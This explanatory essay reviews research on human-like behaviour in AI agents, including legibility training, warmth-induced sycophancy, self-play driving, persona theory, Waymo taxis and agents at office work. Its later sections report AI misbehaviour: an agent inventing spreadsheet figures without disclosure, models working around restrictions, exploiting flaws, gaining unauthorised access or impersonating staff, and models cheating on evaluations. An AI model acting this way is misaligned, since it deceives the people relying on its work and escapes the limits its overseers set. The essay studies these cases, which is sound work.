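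In a second test, a weak model judged whether a complete piece of reasoning was correct. On maths problems, it did better with reasoning from the models that had scored well on the first test. On science questions, this advantage disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning, probably because checking a claim about chemistry requires knowing some chemistry. No people took part in either test, so the results don't show which model's reasoning people would find easiest to follow.

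### Training for solutions that others can check

Some researchers have trained models directly to write solutions that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family solely to get grade-school maths problems right. Its accuracy rose, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

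Kirchner and colleagues then added a second, much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its "helpful" role, the main model, or prover, tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role it tries to write convincing but incorrect ones. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions and becomes harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to make its solutions easier to check.

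The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the verifier scores them. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average for that problem. The helpful prover's reward is

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above 0
- −V′ if the solution is incorrect and V′ is above 0
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

Suppose four solutions have V′ scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, and only the second is incorrect. The rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. The third and fourth solutions are correct, but they earn no more than the incorrect one because the verifier rated them unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because a version that put correctness first worked less well in training. The rule may be one reason the prover loses some accuracy.

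After several rounds, the helpful prover was much better at maths than the original model, and people could check its solutions about as well as the original's. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the gap at about 20 percentage points (60% accuracy against 80%).

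That loss is much larger than the one from DeepSeek's language reward, but the requirement was also much stricter. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the conflict by working out the answer first and then writing a separate proof. Kim and Lee tried a version of this with two models. They trained a "solver" only for correctness and a "translator" to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer.

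In their tests, the solver got 57.0% of problems right alone and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained in the earlier way got 22.3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using two models, because the single model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the loss of accuracy. They did not test the solutions on human readers, but observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better structured.

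Similarly, the block-stacking robot could keep its efficient plan and explain it instead of changing it. But a translated proof shows only that an answer is correct. The solver may have reached the answer in a completely different way, so the proof reveals little about how the system reasons. That may not matter for a maths problem, but it matters a great deal for a decision that nobody can check independently.

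### Training models to be warm

In the coin-collecting game, people preferred partners they saw as warm, and companies now train chatbots to be empathetic and friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this training makes chatbots less accurate.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

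The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the test. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues report increases of 10 to 30 points in their summary, well above this average for plain questions.

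They also added a remark from the user to some of the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user added | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| An emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

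Several checks make it unlikely that the training simply damaged the models. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter, and shorter replies contained more errors, but after adjusting for length the increase in errors was still 7.0 points.

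The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed most of the problem.

Asking a model to be warm, without extra training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training that balances warmth and accuracy better. Messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may also be rare in practice.

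### Human-likeness or agreeableness

Ibrahim and colleagues compared two human manners, warm and cold, and accuracy suffered only under the warm one. They measured warmth by calculating how much more likely a reply would be after words such as "my friend said" than after "the stranger said". The other cold speakers included an examiner and an enemy. Strangers and examiners are as human as friends are, so although the warm models may sound more human, the experiment didn't compare human-like models with machine-like ones.

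The training also combined several changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) printed the rewriting instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The instructions called for contractions and a relaxed, conversational style, along with reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. A model could learn the conversational style without becoming more inclined to agree with people, but reassurance, encouragement and validation are much closer to telling people what they want to hear.

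The pattern of errors suggests that the warm models were less accurate mainly because they tended to agree with users. The accuracy gap between the warm and original models was widest when users were sad or mistaken, which is when a correction is least welcome. But agreement can't explain all the errors, because the warm models also made more mistakes on trivia questions where the user had expressed no opinion. Perhaps the warm style draws on casual conversation, in which people are less careful about facts, though the study didn't test this.

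Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the link between warmth and error. People often soften hard truths to protect a relationship, so a model that learns from human writing may learn warmth and evasion together. Alternatively, people who rate models' replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. In the first case, the model loses accuracy by imitating one particular human habit, and people can be warm without it, as when a good doctor is kind to a frightened patient and still gives the right diagnosis.

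Ibrahim and colleagues therefore suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Nobody yet knows whether either method would preserve both qualities. A simpler experiment would keep the contractions and conversational tone but leave out the reassurance and validation. If the extra errors disappeared, that would show that a model can sound human without becoming less accurate.

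## Human-like behaviour that nobody trained for

The warm chatbots and the drivers anchored to human data resembled people because researchers trained them to. Other agents have come to move, drive, play or talk in familiar ways without being rewarded for it in training. Some work under the same physical limits as people and animals, some act in a world that people designed, and language models learn from what people write. The simulated robot hand, however, moved much like a person's only after learning from demonstrations.

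### Gaits that save energy

Unlike an animal, a robot in training doesn't tire, so wasted effort has no consequence unless the designers penalize it. In *LoComposition* (2026), a four-legged robot trained to cross rough ground without an energy penalty settled on bounding, which uses a lot of energy. When the researchers added the penalty, the robot trotted instead, although the penalty doesn't specify which feet should touch the ground or when. Its cost of transport, the energy needed to carry a given weight a given distance, fell by 76%, and it could still cross rough ground.

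*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) compared three hand-programmed gaits on a simulated four-legged robot: walking, trotting and bouncing, a variation on galloping. Each was efficient only at certain speeds, much as in horses, and walking used the least energy at low speeds. The researchers then trained the robot to save energy at 0.375, 0.9 and 1.5 metres per second. It learned the most efficient gait for each speed and used less energy than the programmed versions, which didn't optimise the swing of the feet.

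These gaits resemble a horse's because the robot has four legs, and the need to save energy gives a machine no reason to copy habits that don't save any. Designers also have to choose how heavily to penalise energy use, and *LoComposition* reports that this choice trades efficiency against the ability to cross difficult ground. Still, the video-game agents that spun on the spot had no need to save energy and so no reason to stop, whereas a battery-powered robot does need to save it, so a natural gait can come from doing the job well.

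### Driving without human examples

Lanes, junctions and traffic restrict everyone on the road, so agents might learn to drive like people just by driving a great deal. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using a simulator called Gigaflow. It put up to 150 road users at a time on eight artificial maps, which were stretched and flipped for variety. One network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, and it was trained without any recordings of human driving. In under ten days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors, it drove 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the whole run came to under $8,000.

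The trained agent beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On the largest, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In these tests, simple rules controlled the other vehicles, and only the starting positions and some of the routes came from people. The results are therefore weak evidence that the agent would fit in with real drivers, although the researchers describe the tests as driving among human drivers. In a separate test, where every road user was a copy of the same agent set to drive cautiously, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

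They measured realism with the 2023 edition of the Waymo benchmark described earlier. A program receives the first 1.1 seconds of a traffic recording and simulates the next 8 seconds many times. The score depends on how probable the real road users' behaviour is, judging by the simulations. The table gives the overall score and two of its nine components.

| Who controls the traffic | Overall | Speed | Collisions |
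|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.155 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Nobody (all stay still) | 0.501 | 0.041 | 0.947 |
| Gigaflow agent | 0.619 | 0.261 | 0.947 |
| Best imitation model listed | 0.659 | 0.429 | 0.959 |
| The human recording itself | 0.722 | 0.561 | 1.000 |

Traffic in which no vehicle moves scores 0.501, partly because stationary vehicles rarely crash or leave the road. The Gigaflow agent closes about half of the gap between that score and the human recording's, and the imitation model closes about 70%. These proportions are rough because some of the scores come from a different set of recordings. The agent trails the imitation model most on speed, as one might expect, since it was never shown how fast people drive.

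Two other choices affected the score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a scripted controller to move the pedestrians, and they added small random errors to every position to mimic the noise in the recordings. The noise alone raised the overall score by two points.

### What the reward already contained

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their Gigaflow reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it. Any version of the task would include rewards for reaching destinations and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. But the Gigaflow reward also reflects how people think one ought to drive, because it penalises harsh acceleration, driving against traffic, reversing and running red lights, and favours staying near the centre of the lane.

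Some of the agent's patience also came from the designers. They deducted a little reward for each moment of driving, but not while a vehicle was standing still, so that agents would be more willing to wait. They also limited red lights to ten seconds during training. Future rewards lost 0.1% of their value with every 0.3-second step, so a ten-second wait reduced the value of later rewards by about 3%. A one-minute wait would have reduced it by 18%, and the agent might then have earned more reward by running the light.

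The designers gave each simulated driver its own random weights for most of the terms, so some were careful, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. For the tests, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the weights themselves, choosing one of the driving styles the network had learned.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents by plain self-play, with a reward that specified almost nothing about driving style. Compared with the recorded drivers, the agents were on average 13.3 metres out of place along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres out to the side. The road, together with starting points and destinations taken from the recordings, was enough to put them on roughly the human path, but they drove much faster than the human drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human data cut the two errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

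### Which traffic rules appear by themselves

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained agents on a detailed map of the city, then set up situations to test particular rules.

| Rule | What training contained | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Routes that followed legal connections between lanes | Obeyed in 127 of 128 cases |
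| Give way when leaving a side road | Lines on the map, but no penalty for ignoring them | The side-road vehicle gave way in 41% of cases |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing | Pedestrians, but no reward for letting them cross | Stopped in 39% of cases |
| Stop at a red light | A penalty for driving over the line | Sometimes drove round the line |

The agents followed a traffic rule most reliably where the legal routes already reflected it. At side roads, they never collided in the 63 test cases, but the vehicle on the main road gave way more often than the vehicle on the side road, which should have yielded. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case, so the agents had evidently found some other way to settle who went first. This worked between copies of the same agent, but human drivers would expect the vehicle on the main road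 to have priority.

When a pedestrian was already walking across, the agent drove behind them in 71% of cases, drove in front of them in 15% and stopped in 14%. The agent was rewarded for avoiding collisions and saving time. Passing close behind someone does both, but few pedestrians would be comfortable with it.

The red-light failure came from a gap in the penalty. The agent was penalised for touching a line that covered only the lane entering the junction, so it could avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected happened this way. Most of the others came from a difference between their definition of a violation and the benchmark's.

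Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the one in these tests had only 57 years of driving experience, so more training might fix some of the faults. Gigaflow's agent rarely ran red lights, though Sisask and colleagues believe that its penalty for doing so was very similar to their own agent's. More training seems less likely to teach agents to give way at the lines. Agents need some convention for who goes first, but if the reward ignores the lines, a convention based on them is no better than any other that avoids crashes.

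Designers can also get better results without demonstrations by writing more of the rules into the simulator. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) penalised violations of the main traffic rules and filled real maps with roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Their agents scored 0.632 on the benchmark edition that Gigaflow used. Chang and colleagues' agents had scored 0.741 for vehicles on the 2024 edition, using a guide trained on human data. The new agents scored 0.740 without one and collided less often, at 0.6% against 3.6%.

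Human data still helped in other respects. The new agents' closest simulated attempts were on average 6.1 metres from the recorded paths, compared with 4.1 metres for the agents with the guide. For pedestrians and cyclists, realism was 0.688 without human data and 0.729 with it. People on foot have fewer written rules to follow than drivers, which may be why rules are a poorer substitute for data in their case.

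Wu and colleagues also report that their agents drove on the left in places with left-hand traffic, without specific instruction. But the simulator penalises driving against the direction of a lane, and the map sets those directions, so the agents didn't need to discover the local custom.

### Familiar play styles that don't convince players

The rules of a game can lead people and agents to play in similar ways. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, van Ham (2025) built a small turn-based game in which two players recruit soldiers, compete for gold and try to destroy each other's tower. Van Ham measured each player's style over a whole game by aggressiveness, management and exploration. Agents trained by reinforcement learning against a rule-based opponent developed styles like people's without learning from any human games.

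Part of the resemblance may have come from how van Ham built the agents. One layer chose a strategy for each soldier from a fixed list (attack, defend, or hold one of two gold mines), and another picked targets that fit the strategy. The agents could change strategy only when they were much more confident in the new one. People probably also think in terms of strategies like these and don't rethink everything each turn. The three measures are also broad, so two players can be equally aggressive overall while attacking in different places.

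People who played against the agents didn't necessarily find the ones with more human-like styles more believable. They judged the agents more by whether they seemed intelligent and fair. An agent can therefore develop a human-like overall style by itself and still not seem human to its opponent.

### Characters learned from text

Language models start with much more human behaviour than a map or a game can supply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of what the models do with it. The paper comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

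Before a language model becomes a chatbot, pre-training teaches it to predict the next words in a vast collection of text. Some of that text might be a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a reference for a job they both want. To continue the story well, the model has to work out what someone with his ambitions would write. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines. Later training on conversations selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

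According to this account, training the Assistant to give a certain reply makes it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. For example, researchers have trained models to slip security flaws into code that users asked for. The models went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the training examples contained no such statements. This makes sense if the models had learned that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. When researchers changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request no longer suggested malice. This comparison is some of the best evidence for the account.

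Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that developers had no obvious reason to train. A Claude model wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own laptop.

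Measurements of activity inside the models also support this account. In GPT-4o, one pattern of activity grows stronger after training that makes the model malicious, and researchers can increase or reduce the malicious behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. In several other models, a pattern associated with being the Assistant exists before the models are trained on conversations, and at that stage it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

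### Mistakes that no person would make

Some errors are hard to reconcile with a human-like character. Models good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct.

Marks and colleagues compare such errors to a novel in which a character gives the wrong boiling point for water. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer, but either way the author is still writing a character. The researchers suggest that the arithmetic reply came from combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one in which it answers "no" to simple sums because they look like trick questions and one in which it knows the answer.

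These explanations are plausible, but they make the account hard to refute, because its proponents can count human-like behaviour in its favour and explain strange behaviour as a failed attempt at being human-like. The account is more useful where it makes predictions, as it does about the effects of changing the training text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text produced a better-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of harmful ones produced a worse-behaved assistant.

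The researchers are themselves unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the account covers. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before conversation training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected the words the trained model wrote for the user, so the model was doing more than predicting what each speaker would probably say.

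Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the model might have goals of its own behind the character, or that the Assistant's traits might leak into other text. They don't think the evidence settles the matter. Programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue goals with no human characters to draw on, so more reinforcement learning could also give language models behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think it could. The account also doesn't clearly predict whether written reasoning will stay readable or drift from ordinary language.

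### Inheriting human faults

A model that learns from people can pick up traits that make it worse at its job. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic, and Marks and colleagues note that these episodes seemed to coincide with worse reasoning and decisions. The panic may have caused the bad decisions, or a desperate position in the game may have caused both. If the panic was the cause, a human trait that nobody had chosen to give the model made it play worse.

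Some inherited traits come from what people have written about machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a few words about not revealing a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. An AI that makes endless paperclips is a stock example of how AI might go wrong, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this response. A reader of science fiction might have predicted the response, even though it doesn't reflect how people behave.

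Training such traits away could have side effects. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model trained to deny having emotions may learn to play a character who has them and hides them. They favour adding better examples for the model to draw on, including fictional AI systems that are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory, which few human characters have had to come to terms with.

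### Passing for a person on request

Learning from human text doesn't make a chatbot pass for a person by default. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person more often than not when it was instructed to adopt a human persona, but usually picked the person when it wasn't.

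This fits the idea that later training makes one character the default while leaving others available. The default Assistant is polite, well informed and fairly easy to recognise, but a short description can bring out a different character. The model learned to sound like particular kinds of people from its training data, and whoever wrote the instructions chose to have it do so here. The test also covers only a few minutes of conversation, and the only task was to seem human. An agent with other work to do might do that work better or worse while playing a character.

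### What "not designed for" can mean

No training objective in these cases measured how closely the agent resembled a person. But the Gigaflow agents' lane-keeping and patience reflect the researchers' choices about the reward, and a chatbot's talk of "our ancestors" comes from text that its developers chose to train it on. Such behaviour is emergent only in the sense that the designers didn't specify it directly.

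One way to find out where a behaviour came from is to remove a possible source and train again. The four-legged robot stopped trotting when training no longer penalised energy use, so the trot depended on that penalty. A similar test for Gigaflow would remove the reward terms for comfort, lane-keeping and red lights one at a time, retraining and measuring realism after each removal. If the driving stayed human-like, the road and the other traffic would explain most of the resemblance.

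The source of a behaviour also affects how far a designer can rely on it. A battery-powered robot has a lasting reason to move efficiently, whereas an agent that stops at red lights only to avoid a penalty may learn to drive round the stop line instead.

Nobody can run the same test on a chatbot, because a chatbot can't be built without human text. Developers can only change which text it learns from and what they reward afterwards. They start with human-like behaviour and decide which parts of it to keep. Someone who wants an agent to stay calm through a long, frustrating task may have to train it to be less like the people whose writing it learned from.

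## Agents in use: driving, office work and coding

Once an agent is in use, most of what people learn about it comes from watching what it does. Researchers can retrain a simulated robot without its energy penalty to see whether it still trots, but they can't do this with a fleet of taxis already carrying passengers.

Observing agents in real use captures things that laboratory tests leave out. Other drivers at a junction are in a hurry, did not volunteer for an experiment and can get hurt. A client may act on a spreadsheet full of invented figures. But there is rarely a comparison group, such as the same taxis on the same streets with last year's software, and several things usually change at once. People also tend to report what surprises them, so an illegal U-turn by a driverless car makes the news while thousands of legal turns go unmentioned.

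### Taxis that stopped giving way

Waymo, whose traffic recordings trained some of the simulated drivers, also runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The taxis used to be extremely cautious. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company has since tried to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One regular passenger, who had once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car, used to avoid taking one downtown. She now thinks they get around as well as an Uber driver, maybe better.

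In a 2025 NPR radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley described a change in how Waymo's cars behave at four-way stops. When two cars arrive together, the more assertive driver usually goes first, whatever the rule about the car on the right. A Waymo used to always let the other car go, but now it is more likely to take its turn, as a person would.

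The old Waymo was less human-like than the new one but probably easier to predict, at least for drivers who knew it would wait. A visitor who had never seen one might not have understood why it didn't move. The new behaviour should suit the visitor better because it resembles what other cars do, though human drivers at a four-way stop are not very predictable either.

In the simulations, pushing the agents towards human driving slowed them down. Waymo's cars were already slower and more deferential than human drivers, so driving more like a human meant driving more boldly. There is no reason to expect the two changes to affect safety in the same way.

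### Whether the bolder cars are safer

Witnesses have reported a good deal of rule-breaking by Waymos. According to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, which many human drivers do although it is technically illegal. One man told Bindley that a waiting Waymo started to accelerate just after he had walked past the front of it. Others saw cars change lanes without signalling. In San Bruno, south of San Francisco, two police officers pulled a Waymo over for making a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign, and a Waymo operator apologised through the car's speaker. At the time, California police could not cite a driverless car, though the law was about to change.

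These reports describe both deliberate choices and possible mistakes. Ludwick said that Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, because the rule against crossing the line conflicts with the rule against blocking traffic. That behaviour was deliberate, but the car in San Bruno may simply have missed the sign. Waymo would not comment on particular incidents, and it says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road. The reports suggest that the cars now follow some rules less strictly, but they don't show how large the difference is, which would require a count of violations per mile before and after the change.

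Waymo's overall safety record looks strong. The company told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver in five cities, and it reports 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Even if the comparison is fair, a fleet-wide total can't show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous when they became more assertive.

Serious crashes are too rare to settle the question quickly. Suppose human drivers have 20 per 100 million miles and the taxis have about two. If the new software doubled the taxis' rate, the expected number in the next 10 million miles would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. The most likely result would be no serious crashes either way.

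Counting minor collisions would answer the question sooner, and a change in driving style might affect these collisions most. A driver who expects the car in front to go may run into it when it hesitates, so bolder cars might be hit from behind less often, but they might also hit more things themselves. The passenger who now takes Waymos downtown says they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a human driver would. A useful comparison would count both kinds of collision per mile, in the same city, under the old software and the new.

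Even people who break the rules may not want a machine to copy them. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she rolls through stop signs only when it is safe, and dislikes waiting behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when a rolling stop is safe. She had heard of a Waymo doing one, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely.

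### How agents do office work

Bystanders can see what a driving agent is doing on the road, but someone who gives an agent office work often sees only the finished file. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared the steps that people and agents took to complete 16 tasks. The tasks involved data analysis, engineering, computation, writing or design, and included checking attendance records and designing a logo. For each task, the researchers hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any software they liked. Four AI agents did the same tasks.

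A program recorded every mouse and keyboard action, with screenshots. Even after Wang and colleagues merged repeated key presses and scrolls, the average human recording contained 981 actions, far too many to compare one by one. So they cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example when the worker switched from a browser to a code editor. A language model then joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, such as making a header bold and adding borders to format a spreadsheet. The model also described the goal of each step and grouped small steps into larger ones. It then paired the steps in one worker's workflow with those in another's, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand.

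Agents seemed to work much as people do at the level of large steps. Human and agent workflows had 83.0% of their steps in common, compared with 84.0% between people who worked without AI. Of the steps that humans and agents shared, 99.8% came in the same order.

The resemblance mostly disappeared in the smaller steps of each task. Agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and graphics. A person designing a logo usually moves shapes around and looks at the result, whereas an agent writes code to draw it, often without checking how it looks. The agents' smaller steps had a 34.9% match with those of people who used code and a 7.1% match with those of people who didn't.

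Whether the agents count as human-like therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is. Wang and colleagues also point out that any two workers tend to work in similar ways when they use the same tool, so some of the difference may be due to whether a worker programs rather than whether the worker is a person or a machine.

### What the agents' methods cost

The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers but did worse work. Their success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. Wang and colleagues could estimate costs for only one agent, which averaged $0.94 per task with one language model and $2.39 with another. These averages include failed tasks and leave out the time needed to check the work.

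Checking matters because some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, which is easy for a person. It couldn't read the pictures, so it made up plausible numbers and handed in the spreadsheet without saying so, even in its written reasoning. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports it was given and looked for reports online instead. People sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three freelancers who built a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which none of the agents did.

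Working like a person did help in one of these cases. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent a description of how people had handled the bills, it viewed them one at a time, as people had, and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. A similar description didn't help on a data task where the agent couldn't find its way through the folders, apparently because it already knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. These are single examples, but they suggest that human methods are worth copying where the agent has no good method of its own. For cleaning up thousands of rows of data, code works better than a more human-like method.

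The study also found that freelancers who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent much of their time reviewing and debugging what the AI had produced. Observation alone can't show whether the way they used AI caused these differences, because the freelancers chose it for themselves, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the less expert ones were more likely to hand everything over. The group that handed over the whole task was also only about three people, since about a quarter of the 48 human workflows involved AI and a quarter of those used it for the whole task.

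### Benchmark leaders at real work

Wang and colleagues tested agents from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have tried newer models on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they didn't rely on ordinary benchmarks because these tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to do well on them, and many compare new models with older ones rather than with people. On Epoch's tasks, models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and staff hold the results to the standard they expect of one another. The two best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

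In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but none of the six met the standard for employees.

A model can also do well overall and badly at one kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Epoch's results show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects. However, they come from one small organisation with its own idea of good work, so they don't show how the same models would do in a different office.

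The same problem arises when measuring how human-like or predictable behaviour affects task performance. If a benchmark is the only measure, a change that makes an agent's work easier or harder to use may appear to have no effect.

### Incidents and how people count them

Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted inappropriately on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four kinds. In two kinds, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

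An agent that works around a restriction is behaving unpredictably, even when its goal is clear. Someone who sends a colleague to fetch a document can usually assume that the colleague will give up if the door is locked, or at least come back and ask. People seem less able to assume this of an agent.

Agents may affect people who have no connection with them. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the group's site and impersonated staff. Another organisation was running a safety test at the time. The agents did not get access to any private data.

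The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. The company later discovered that the scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first stage of that search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access. In the rest, the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system, so four in 481 million is not a meaningful incident rate.

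Reports from users have the opposite problem, since people who had no trouble rarely write in. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from sites popular with programmers. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% as severe. The site describes them as "Reports, not verified events". They suggest some of what goes wrong when people code with agents, but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions went smoothly. A rise in complaints could mean that agents had got worse or just that more people were using them.

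### Whether more capable models cheat more

Controlled tests at least record how many chances each agent had to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking certain rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

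Cheating can make predictable behaviour seem to reduce task performance more than it does. Suppose one agent completes 60 of 100 tasks properly and fails the rest. Another completes 55 properly and cheats on 15 more, and an automatic check accepts all 70. The first agent scores ten points lower, although it properly completed five more tasks. A developer who trained the second agent to follow the rules might conclude that following rules lowers performance, when the training had only removed false successes.

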